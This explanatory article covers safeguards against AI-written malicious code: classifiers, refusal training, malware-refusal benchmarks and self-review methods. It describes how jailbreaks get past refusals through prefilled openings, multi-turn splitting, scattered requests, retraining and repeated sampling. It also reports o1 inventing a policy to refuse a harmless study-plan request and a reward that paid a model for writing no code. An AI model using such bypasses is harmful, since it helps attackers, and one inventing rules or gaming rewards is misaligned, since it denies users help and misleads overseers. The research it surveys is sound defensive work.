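# Self-checking and output refusal as safeguards against AI-written malicious code

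## What malicious code is and where a check can stop it

Malicious code is software written to damage a computer, spy on its users, extort money or get in without permission. Examples include ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key, and credential stealers, which copy passwords and send them to an attacker. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write working programs from a description in ordinary English, and a model that can write a backup tool has much of the knowledge needed to write ransomware. To guard against this, developers train models to decline certain requests (refusal training) and have them review their own drafts (self-checks). They also run classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that score a request or an answer as allowed or not and can halt the answer.

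Code can also be dangerous by accident. A programmer or a model may write a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to a database, and an attacker can then use the form to read private records. Such code is insecure but not malicious, because it does the job its author wanted and causes harm only when somebody else exploits the flaw. It needs review and repair, and AI developers want their models to help with that. In a July 2026 list of cyber uses, for example, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, counts secure coding and fixing simple or already identified flaws as harmless. Backdoors are harder to classify, because a flaw planted on purpose can consist of the same few characters as an honest mistake. Refusals and blocks are meant to stop only malicious code, so a model that never writes ransomware could still produce thousands of insecure web forms, and a refusal test would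 not detect the problem.

### How a model writes code, and where checks act

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters, such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A two-hundred-line program takes a couple of thousand rounds, and the complete program does not exist as text until the last one. Each round also produces activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, which software can also read.

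Many current models write out their reasoning in plain language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When a model runs as an agent, software executes the commands it writes and returns the results to it as text, so code can do damage while the model is still working. A check can act on the request, inside the model, on the partial answer, on the finished answer, or on the user's account over time.

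A check on the request runs before the model writes anything. This is the cleanest place to stop malicious code because a blocked request yields no code at all, but the check has only the user's wording to go on. That wording may leave out the purpose or hide the harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes attackers who scattered a harmful question through a longer, innocent-looking text. The research concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not malware, but the mechanics are the same. The paper reports that such attempts often became detectable once the model began to answer, because the answer had to put the pieces back together.

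Refusal training works inside the model, changing the network so that the most likely next tokens after a request for ransomware are those of a refusal. An activation classifier, or probe, also works at this level, reading the model's activations instead of its text. The model computes these activations anyway, so reading them takes little extra compute. OpenAI uses probes in higher-risk settings to trigger a further check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user while a separate check judges it, then either resumes the text or stops it permanently. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune probes for each one. A probe that detects exploit-writing will detect it whether the user is a criminal or a hired security tester.

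A streaming check reads the answer as the model produces it, a batch of tokens at a time, so it can examine the code itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first such system, which paired a streaming classifier with one that checked the request. The streaming classifier stopped many common jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and the request classifier caught attempts to evade the streaming one.

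Partial answers are hard to judge, however. The opening lines of a ransomware program and a backup tool can look alike, since both walk through folders and open files. A check that waits for more evidence lets more text through, and nobody can take back text the user has already copied. An answer can also look harmless until it is read with the request, for instance when the user has told the model to substitute harmless names for dangerous ones. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads each new stretch of the answer together with the request.

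Once the answer is finished, a check can examine the whole program and work out what it does. Self-checks often run at this point, and slower, more capable reviewers can too. OpenAI scans all conversations in two tiers. A fast classifier decides whether the topic is biological or cyber risk, and a model trained to reason about safety rules then decides which category of threat, if any, the response falls into. Checking a finished answer takes time, so either the user waits for the verdict or the verdict comes after the user has the code. Even with the complete program, a check can seldom determine whose computer it will run on.

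The remaining place for a check is the account. A user can combine steps that are each permissible, across several sessions or products, into a harmful whole that checks on single exchanges can't detect. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one remedy, hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for harm that appears only in aggregate. This needs stored records. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data for its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, this change had real drawbacks with customers but let the company study jailbreaks. Account checks come late, sometimes after the harm, and someone with several accounts can spread the work among them. Business accounts are harder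 to check because one account may carry the traffic of thousands of people. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each end user so that it can act against one person without affecting the others.

Developers run these checks together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layers of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection that share information. For accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests and the monitors use more context. A check can also steer the model's answer instead of blocking it. When an Anthropic classifier detects a probable attempt to write malware, for example, the system can give the model extra instructions.

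### Why code is a hard case

On many dangerous subjects, the wording of a request is enough to show whether it is harmful. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a recipe for a firebomb with a recipe for a cake, which no competent filter would confuse. Security requests often can't be judged this way, because so much security work is dual use, meaning useful to attackers and defenders alike. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to patch them, or may have stolen the code and want a way into the system that runs it.

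An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not allow. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, often have to show that a flaw is exploitable, and OpenAI offers a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, partly for that purpose. A tester and an intruder can run exactly the same file, and nothing in it shows that the tester has permission and the intruder does not.

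Users can easily invent a purpose for a request. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests that asked for the same actions and differed only in their opening words. All three models refused one and complied with the other. The researchers, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, conclude that a refusal policy should rest on the technical substance of a request. They have experts rate each request on how much of an attack it would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much skill the work demands, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make similar requests.

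One of their examples shows how the first of those ratings rises with what the user asks the model to do. Scanning a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing a working exploit for each flaw contributes the main technical work, and finding live targets and running the exploits against them contributes nearly everything. The method can also distinguish between requests that standard catalogues of attack techniques class together. Two near-identical requests to make a script start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on network equipment, got different ratings because the Windows version has many ordinary uses, while the other is rarer, takes more skill and targets devices with weaker detection.

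The approach estimates how much an answer would help an attacker if the user were one, but does not determine whether the user is. OpenAI's own policy on cyber abuse depends on that missing information, because it forbids dual-use activity carried out with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. Linder and colleagues also concede that experts sometimes disagree on a rating, and that scoring requests one by one misses an attack split into small, unremarkable pieces.

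An agent may also be able to find evidence in its surroundings. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* proposes that an agent asked to break into a well-known website should check whether the address leads to the real site or to a test copy on a local machine before deciding whether to comply. This would help honest testers whose requests sound alarming, but it helps less when an attacker controls what the agent can find out.

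### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic's July 2026 list sorts cyber requests into four categories and sets out how the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should treat each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; programs that wipe data; spyware | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; gaining higher privileges on a system | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
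| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; managing patches; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

The large fraction of blocks in the low-risk row is deliberate. Anthropic blocks these probably harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones, and calls this a safety margin.

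Anthropic sets the boundaries more by expected harm than by technique. It grants that defenders regularly use some of what it prohibits, such as methods for evading antivirus software, but prohibits it because attackers gain far more from it. Reverse-engineering malware is benign while debugging it is prohibited, though both begin with reading the same code. For vulnerabilities, fixing a known flaw is benign, finding one that other models or tools can find is low-risk, and finding one that other widely available models would miss is high-risk. That last boundary depends on what competitors have released, so the same request can change category over time.

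How to handle a request in the high-risk row depends on who is asking and with what authority, which a classifier cannot determine from the text. Under verified access, a developer checks users' identity and work and loosens the blocks for those it verifies. Since October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered three tiers on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The lowest covers defensive work such as malware analysis, the middle one covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and the highest covers the testing of critical infrastructure. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or any request with a stated malicious intent.

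### Counting a check's mistakes

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a check catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly blocks. Because malicious requests are rare, a check can do well on both measures even when most of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong.

To use invented figures, suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious. A check with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 80 of the malicious requests but also blocks about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its blocks are correct. If the developer picks a stricter setting, with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the check catches 95 malicious requests and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its blocks are correct. The stricter setting catches 15 more malicious requests but wrongly blocks about 9,000 more harmless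 ones, or 600 for each extra catch.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the 15 malicious requests would have led to. One working exploit against widely used software might do more harm than wrongly blocking a great many programmers, but 15 clumsy scripts would not. Developers also want to know about the account because the share of blocks that are correct depends on how common malicious requests are. Among accounts already under suspicion, 1 request in 100 might be malicious instead of 1 in 10,000. In a million such requests, the same lenient check would catch 8,000 of the 10,000 malicious ones and wrongly block 990 others, so nearly nine blocks in ten would be correct.

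When Cunningham and colleagues ran their final classifiers on live traffic, the classifiers flagged 0.05% of it, or about 500 in a million, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version. These rates count every flag, correct or not. The classifiers also covered weapons of mass destruction, which few users ask about. Cyber classifiers have to distinguish malicious code from ordinary programming, so a rate that low may be harder for them to reach.

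Recall is harder to measure than false positives because nobody knows how many malicious requests get through in live use. Developers therefore measure it on test sets they build themselves. OpenAI builds its set from borderline cases in real traffic, conversations its investigators supplied, and synthetic examples. A recall figure therefore applies to the cases in the test set, and attackers can make requests unlike them.

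### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A good score on ordinary requests may not last once attackers use jailbreaks, which vary widely in what they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates minor jailbreaks, which get answers to requests that classifiers blocked only out of caution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many different prohibited requests. It is the most serious kind because an attack usually takes several steps, and someone with only narrow jailbreaks may need a new one for each step.

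The number of requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal is not fully settled. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a given field. In their experiments, however, they applied the term only to a technique that got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They called a technique that worked on six or seven a "high-risk vulnerability". The significance of a developer's announcement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the field, the questions, the threshold and how long people looked.

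OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model built on deep learning, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find them for its own models. Both companies aim to make finding one slow and expensive, and to notice quickly when somebody succeeds.

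## Training models to refuse, and the tests on malicious code, 2023 to 2025

After its initial training on a huge body of text, a language model does not tend to refuse requests. It continues whatever text it is given, whether a poem or a request for ransomware. Developers add refusals afterwards, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect sample requests with the answers they want, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust the model to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, graders score them, and developers adjust the model further to make high-scoring answers more likely. The graders can be people or a second model trained to predict people's ratings. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, replaces the scores with pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

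In both stages, the model learns from examples which requests to refuse, without being given a definition of malicious code. It then has to generalise to requests that its trainers did not anticipate. Its refusals also depend on which part of the answer the training changed.

### Refusals in the first few tokens

Safety training mostly changes the opening of a model's answer, according to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, before and after safety training, using 330 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The trained models refused in set phrases, and Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then had the untrained models continue answers that began with such phrases. Untrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests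 on its own, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% when its answer began with a refusal phrase. Ordinary text that begins "I cannot" seldom goes on to comply, and the untrained model already followed that pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to start with a few refusal words.

The researchers then took harmful answers and measured, token by token, how far the trained model's probabilities had moved from the untrained model's. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that. The probability of a whole answer shows why this can pass a safety test:

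P(answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest | request, first token)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even though the second factor hasn't changed. But if something gets the model past the first token, only the second factor matters. Trained Llama produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time when the first forty were.

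Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so graders never penalise how it would continue from there.

This matters for code because a program can run to thousands of tokens, while the refusal may depend on the first few. Once the model has written harmless-looking setup lines, little in its training would make it stop when it reaches the code that encrypts files. An agent that edits an existing file already starts partway through. Applying the finding to code is an inference, since the experiments used general harmful requests and not long programs.

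A partial fix is to train on the missing cases. The researchers made 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, at points up to 100 tokens in, and mixed them with ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. Harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The fix did less against people who can retrain the model. On the original Llama, six training updates on 100 harmful examples had raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions for the first tokens again changed most. Limiting how much retraining could change those predictions kept the rate below 5%, but a developer can impose such a limit only on its own retraining service, not on a model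 people have downloaded.

Later studies have looked further into the answer, but not as far as the length of a program. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) confirms that the effect of standard preference training fades after the opening. A staged method nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100, from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's own scale, but the measurements stop at token 128. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) presents evidence that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. Those signs are much easier to read at special marker tokens inserted into the answer than at the answer's own tokens. A model may therefore have information about harm that it was never trained to act on.

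### Six tests and how they were scored

Meanwhile, other researchers were measuring how often models refused to write malicious code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed thirteen public collections of requests for such code, released between July 2023 and October 2025. Meta's CyberSecEval series began in December 2023 with 1,000 requests covering ten categories from a standard catalogue of attack techniques. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added a test of how often models wrongly refused harmless requests. *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) was the first test devoted to refusing malicious code, and *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents.

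Three more tests followed in 2025. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced MalwareBench, which combines malware requests with known jailbreaks. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) spread requests over several turns of conversation. JAWS-Bench (Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether malicious code written by agents would run.

| Test | Who wrote the requests | What counted as a refusal | Who judged | Check on the code |
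|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 1 and 2, help with attacks | Templates and AI | Not complying with the request | An AI judge | None |
| RMCBench | Researchers, working from AI summaries of malicious code found online | Declining the harmful part, even if the model offered safe code or advice | GPT-4; two researchers checked a sample | None |
| RedCode, malware-writing part | GPT-4, working from real malware; researchers reviewed each batch | A direct refusal, scored 0 out of 5 | GPT-4 | Compiler and antivirus scan |
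| MalwareBench | Experts; 11 jailbreak methods then altered the requests | Declining to answer | Three AI judges; experts labelled 300 answers for comparison | None; judges graded the text from 1 to 4 |
| MoCHA | AI, with manual spot checks | Rejecting the request | Automated scoring | None; refusal rates only |
| JAWS-Bench | Taken from RMCBench, plus unfinished malicious programs | Not complying | Automated judge with four stages | Whether the code parsed and ran |

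The models tested, such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5, are long out of date, so the percentages do not describe current models.

### What changed the refusal rate

The eleven models tested in RMCBench refused an average of 28.71% of its 473 requests. They refused 60.80% of written requests that contained an openly malicious word such as "virus", but only 28.43% of those that described what the program should do without such a word. The models seem to have reacted more to vocabulary than to function. The two groups weren't matched pairs, though, so some of the gap may come from differences in the tasks.

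Adding jailbreak text to requests from the second group raised the average refusal rate to 36.18%. GPT-4's rate rose from 35.29% to 56.00%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 22.55% to 4.00%. Chen and colleagues took the jailbreaks from a public website and note that most were designed for GPT-3.5. A well-known jailbreak may make a newer model more likely to refuse because it suggests that the user has malicious intent.

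Refusals were rarest when the request already contained malicious code. Models refused to complete such code 15.36% of the time and to translate it into another programming language 7.29% of the time. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they gave models the outline of a malicious function to fill in, and they suspect that safety training had not covered requests in the form of code. In an unpublished test of thirteen coding models, Young and Moody found that models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but fewer of the matching requests for code, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. The translation failures are probably the least serious, because a user who asks for a translation already has the malware.

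Splitting a task across a conversation lowered refusals further. On MoCHA, refusal rates were lower for multi-turn requests than for single-turn ones, by 45.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 54.1 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model. The early steps in such a sequence are often harmless, and refusing them would be a mistake, so the model has to detect when the steps together become harmful.

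Some of the failure to refuse came from a gap in training data. After Zhou and colleagues trained the Qwen model on about 10,000 of their examples, its refusal rate rose from 49.0% to 79.8% on their own tests and from 66.4% to 90.2% on RMCBench requests, while its coding score barely changed.

A model could get a perfect score on any of these tests by refusing everything. Bhatt and colleagues noticed that training models to reject unsafe requests also made them reject safe ones, and proposed measuring this with a false refusal rate, the share of safe requests a model refuses. Their test deliberately uses harmless requests about security that may look malicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these requests, but CodeLlama-70B, Meta's large coding model, refused 70%.

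On MalwareBench, a later test, CodeLlama-70B refused 76.86% of jailbreak requests, the second-highest rate among 29 models after OpenAI's o1. The researchers attributed this to its thorough safety training. But the model had also refused many harmless requests, so much of its resistance may have been a reluctance to answer anything related to security.

### Judges that disagree

Most of these tests produced thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so the researchers used another AI model to judge which ones were refusals. The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of model under test. Li and colleagues scored the same answers to their jailbreak requests with three judges. The average refusal rate was 45.05% with GPT-4o as the judge, 40.68% with Llama 3.3 and 63.20% with GPT-4o-mini. On the 300 answers that experts had labelled, GPT-4o-mini had a false-negative rate of 25%,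 against 7% and 3% for the other two, which is consistent with it mistaking compliance for refusal. The paper's overall figures also differ. In the abstract, refusals fall from 60.93% to 39.92% once jailbreaks are added, but the average with jailbreaks in the main results table is 49.65%.

In RMCBench, GPT-4 recognised refusals well but was less reliable at identifying harmful answers. Two researchers checked a sample of 269 answers and agreed with 60 of the 65 that GPT-4 had marked as refusals. Of the 195 it had marked as harmful, they thought 27 were "unclear", often because the answers contained only meaningless fragments of code. A count of harmful answers based on GPT-4's labels would therefore have been too high.

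None of the thirteen collections that Young and Moody reviewed includes a standard statistic for how well independent raters agreed on what was a refusal. Young and Moody also argue that nobody can compare refusal rates across collections, because the requests differ so much. Two tests of attacks on code interpreters, the tools in which a chatbot runs its own code, produced very different results. In CyberSecEval 2, models complied with between 13% and 47% of such requests. In CIRCLE, a 2025 test, OpenAI's o4-mini refused only 7.1% and GPT-4.1 only 0.5%. We can't tell from these results whether models got worse, because CIRCLE's requests were about using up memory, processor time or disk space, and half of them had a plausible innocent purpose, while the older set included breaking out of the interpreter.

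In 2026 Young and Moody released their own set of 1,554 requests, which addresses some of this. A panel of five AI judges, each from a different company, sorted them into requests for working code and requests for knowledge.

### Low refusal rates and working malware

A model that doesn't refuse may still produce nothing an attacker can use. RedCode is the best evidence of this, because it reports refusal, completeness and antivirus detection separately. GPT-4 refused 22 of 160 requests for malware, and an AI judge rated the code complete in 104 cases. VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus products, flagged 7 programs. When the researchers ran Mistral-7B, a small open model, as an agent that could test and revise its code, it refused no requests and produced 2 programs that VirusTotal flagged.

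Guo and colleagues conclude that AI-written malware was still far behind human-written malware. That is plausible for 2024, but antivirus detection is an imperfect measure of whether malicious code works. Scanners are best at recognising malware that resembles known samples, so new malicious code can work and go unflagged. A program can also be flagged without working. The number of programs that worked could therefore be higher or lower than 7.

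JAWS-Bench measures more than refusal because it runs the code. Young and Moody report that agents went along with 61% of written requests on average, and that 27% of the requests led to code that ran from start to finish. So more than half of the cases that a refusal test would have counted as failures produced no running program. When agents had to fill a gap in a malicious project of several files, the attack succeeded 75% of the time by the judge's standard, and 32% of the results were ready to deploy. A program that runs in a test environment may still fail on a defended computer.

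A model that writes code poorly is safer by accident. CodeGen-Multi, the smallest model on MalwareBench, answered nearly half the requests, but mostly with irrelevant text. This protection weakens as models improve. In RedCode, models that did better on an ordinary programming test also tended to write more complete malware, with a correlation of 0.448. The exceptions were models that refused, such as Claude Opus, which programs well but refused 98.9% of the requests and completed about 1%. Refusal therefore matters most in the models that could do the most damage. The third CyberSecEval, in August 2024, tested models' ability to do damage more directly, by having an agent attempt a complete simulated ransomware attack on a Windows machine.

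### High refusal rates and persistent attackers

A high refusal rate can also mislead. AdvBench, the oldest of the thirteen collections, contains short, blunt requests, and by 2025 even weak models refused nearly all of them. Zhou and colleagues tested several models on AdvBench's code requests and on other sets. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.2% of the AdvBench requests, but only 12.9% of those from RMCBench and 20.5% of those from MoCHA. Anyone who saw only the AdvBench result would have thought the model safe. AdvBench has also been public since 2023, so developers have had plenty of time to train on similar requests.

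Fixed tests usually give each request one try, while an attacker can try again. If a model refuses a certain request 99% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent. Some requests fail every time, which lowers the attacker's chances, but attackers also learn from their failures. Qi and colleagues found that trained Llama gave almost no harmful answers under normal conditions, but when they sampled its answers repeatedly under varied settings, the attack success rate on the same requests reached 54.9%. Their deeper training reduced this to 11.3%. Later tests by attackers who adapt to a model's defences have revealed much more than any fixed list.

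Refusal training also does not protect against malicious code written in response to an innocent request. Scam2Prompt, a 2025 project that Young and Moody include in their review, collected 1,559 ordinary programming requests that had led four widely used models to write code containing links to scam websites. Across a wider set of models, the same requests produced such code between 12.7% and 43.8% of the time. Refusing these requests would have been a mistake, and only a check on the code itself could have found the links.

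## Models that review their own output

The model that wrote a program is the obvious candidate to check it. It can already read the programming language and has the user's earlier messages, and the developer doesn't have to build a second system. Since 2023, researchers have tried running this self-check after the answer, partway through it and before it begins.

### A second pass over the finished answer

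The simplest self-check needs no training. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) inserted a model's finished answer into a fixed question asking whether the text was harmful. They gave the question to a fresh copy of the same model or to a different model, and counted a "yes" as a block. The reviewing model received the answer but not the request, so an attacker's wording could affect it only through the answer. However, this also left it with no information about what the user wanted.

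The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2 on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each. Each model caught 49 of its 50 harmful answers. GPT-3.5 flagged none of its own harmless answers, while Llama 2 flagged 9%. When the question about harm came before the answer instead of after it, Llama 2's false-positive rate rose to 42%, and the answers it wrongly flagged included instructions for opening a spreadsheet. Even with the question after the answer, Llama 2 wrongly flagged 38% of the harmless answers written by GPT-3.5.

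Phute and colleagues say that the method cuts the success of attacks to "virtually 0", but 50 cases per model is a small sample for that claim. A check that misses one case in 50 could have a true miss rate of about 10%. The cases were also easy. The researchers chose explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, and their published examples concern propaganda and explosives. A port scanner, which lists the services a computer exposes to a network, contains nothing as obviously harmful.

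The review adds little computation, because the reviewer reads the answer once and writes a few words. Phute and colleagues contrast this with an earlier defence that increased generation time by 300% because it repeatedly generated and re-evaluated text. Any check on a finished answer causes a delay, which is a bigger problem for long programs.

### Resetting in the middle of an answer

A model can also stop partway through a harmful answer and start over. Ordinary safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens, so a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to finish it. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) adds a special reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software discards the answer so far and returns only what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement,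 which may help it avoid the same mistake.

Training took two stages. For the first, the researchers took harmful answers and used a separate classifier to find a point where the partial text had already become harmful. They then trained the model to continue from that point with a reset and a safe answer, by minimising

−log P(reset + safe answer | request + harmful start) − log P(safe answer | request)

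The first term trains the model to recover from a harmful start, and the second is ordinary training on good answers. The harmful start appears only as a condition, so the model gets no reward for writing it.

After the first stage alone, Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2% of the safety tests. The second stage used direct preference optimisation, with pairs of answers that taught the model when a reset was worthwhile. In one kind of pair, the preferred answer began harmfully, reset and became safe, while the rejected answer continued without resetting. In the other kind, the preferred answer was safe throughout, while the rejected answer began safely, then reset and became harmful. After this second stage, Llama reset in 49.9% of the tests.

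Resets lowered the share of unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful requests from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% for the smaller Gemma-2-2B, compared with models trained on the same data without resets. Resets helped more against repeated attempts. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each request, ordinary Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of the requests, compared with 16% for the version with resets. An attack built to suppress the reset succeeded 21% of the time, down from 73%. Another kind of attack still succeeded 37% of the time on Llama and 60% on Gemma. Zhang and colleagues concluded that all of their models were far from adequately robust.

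In the safety tests, resets added about one second before the first useful text and reduced throughput by about 12%. Resets were common in these tests, but the comparison Llama had given unsafe answers to only about 5% of the requests, so many of the resets must have discarded harmless text. On non-safety requests, the models almost never reset, and general helpfulness scores changed little. Those requests covered subjects such as mathematics and writing, so we can't infer from them how often the model would reset while helping a penetration tester.

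Starting again takes a lot of computation when the model has already written hundreds of lines. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes returning to the offending passage and replacing only that. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) simplifies this by having the model produce one token for the type of violation and another for how far back to go. The developer can adjust how readily the model backtracks for each type, such as by making it stricter about malware than about rude language.

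Partial repair suits a legitimate program with one forbidden function. If the whole program exists to steal passwords, replacing one function still leaves the user with the rest. Any kind of backtracking also requires the software to withhold text from the user. Backtracking is less effective for an agent, because deleting a command from the text does not undo what the command did.

### Reasoning from written rules

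OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains a model on the text of its rules and has it reason about them before it answers. Neither of the two designs above includes giving the model the text of its rules, and ordinary refusal training doesn't either. OpenAI used the method for o1 and its other early reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before each answer.

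OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Given a request and the relevant safety rules, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, so nobody has to write example answers by hand. A grader model, which also has the rules, scores the results and filters out poor ones. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what remains. Because the reasoning cites rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn their content. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the grader again has the rules and rewards answers that follow them.

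The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 gave safe answers to 92% of a difficult set of requests, up from 71.3% for GPT-4o, an earlier model without this reasoning. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, o1 answered 94%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. The tests also covered prohibited content in general, such as hate speech and criminal advice, and had no separate score for malicious code.

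Reasoning about rules also introduced a new kind of mistake. OpenAI used another model to look for deception in about 100,000 responses to synthetic requests. The monitor found 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one published example, a user asked for help with a study plan for a university application, and the model refused because it reasoned that this would be cheating. The rate of 0.09% is low, but the requests were not chosen to be sensitive, and security work gives a model far more opportunities to invent a rule.

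The extra computation goes into the reasoning that the model generates before the user sees anything, so the amount depends on how long the reasoning is. Training the rules into the model saves some computation because the model doesn't have to process a long rulebook with every request.

According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI switched in 2025 from refusal training, used for o3, to "safe-completion" training, used for GPT-5 Thinking. The newer training rewards the model mainly for whether its answer is safe rather than whether it refused. This suits dual-use requests better than a choice between full help and none. For example, a model could explain how a type of malware spreads and how to detect it without supplying a working copy.

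### PurpCode: rules for code

The most direct application of self-review to programming is *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), in which a University of Illinois team trained open coding models to write a safety analysis before each answer. Their rules covered both malicious and insecure code, and they tested the two separately.

In the first stage, "rule learning", the researchers gave the model general safety rules and, for coding tasks, hints about the weaknesses a request might lead to. The model wrote several answers with reasoning, automatic checks rejected the bad ones, and the researchers trained it on the rest. The second stage was reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. A code analyser checked for security flaws, test cases showed whether programs worked, and a language model judged whether an answer helped an attacker. Another language-model judge penalised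 refusals of basic security questions.

Under the first version of the reward, the model could score full marks on secure-coding tasks by writing nothing, because an answer with no code contains no insecure code. Liu and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for insecure code. Writing code then has the higher expected reward only if the model has more than an 80% chance of writing it securely. A higher reward for refusals would have made the model refuse more often, and a lower one would have encouraged it to write code that was less likely to be secure.

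The team's controlled experiment, on a model with 14 billion parameters, shows what each stage contributed.

| Measure | Before training | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to standard requests for help with attacks | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Safe answers to red-team requests for help with attacks | 96.1% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Secure code in response to red-team requests | 47.9% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
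| Answers to harmless requests that resemble attacks | 90.1% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| Programming problems solved (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |

PurpCode's large gains were in secure code and in answering harmless requests. An older method, SafeCoder, did almost as well on one test of secure code but answered only 26.3% of the harmless requests that resemble attacks. On malicious requests PurpCode had little room to improve, and on the standard set of 1,000 it got worse, with unsafe answers rising from about 9 to 38. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to randomness. Chance in the answers would not usually produce so large a rise, although another training run might have come out differently. The training mix may also have contributed, since only about 8,000 of the 143,000 requests used in reinforcement learning concerned help with attacks.

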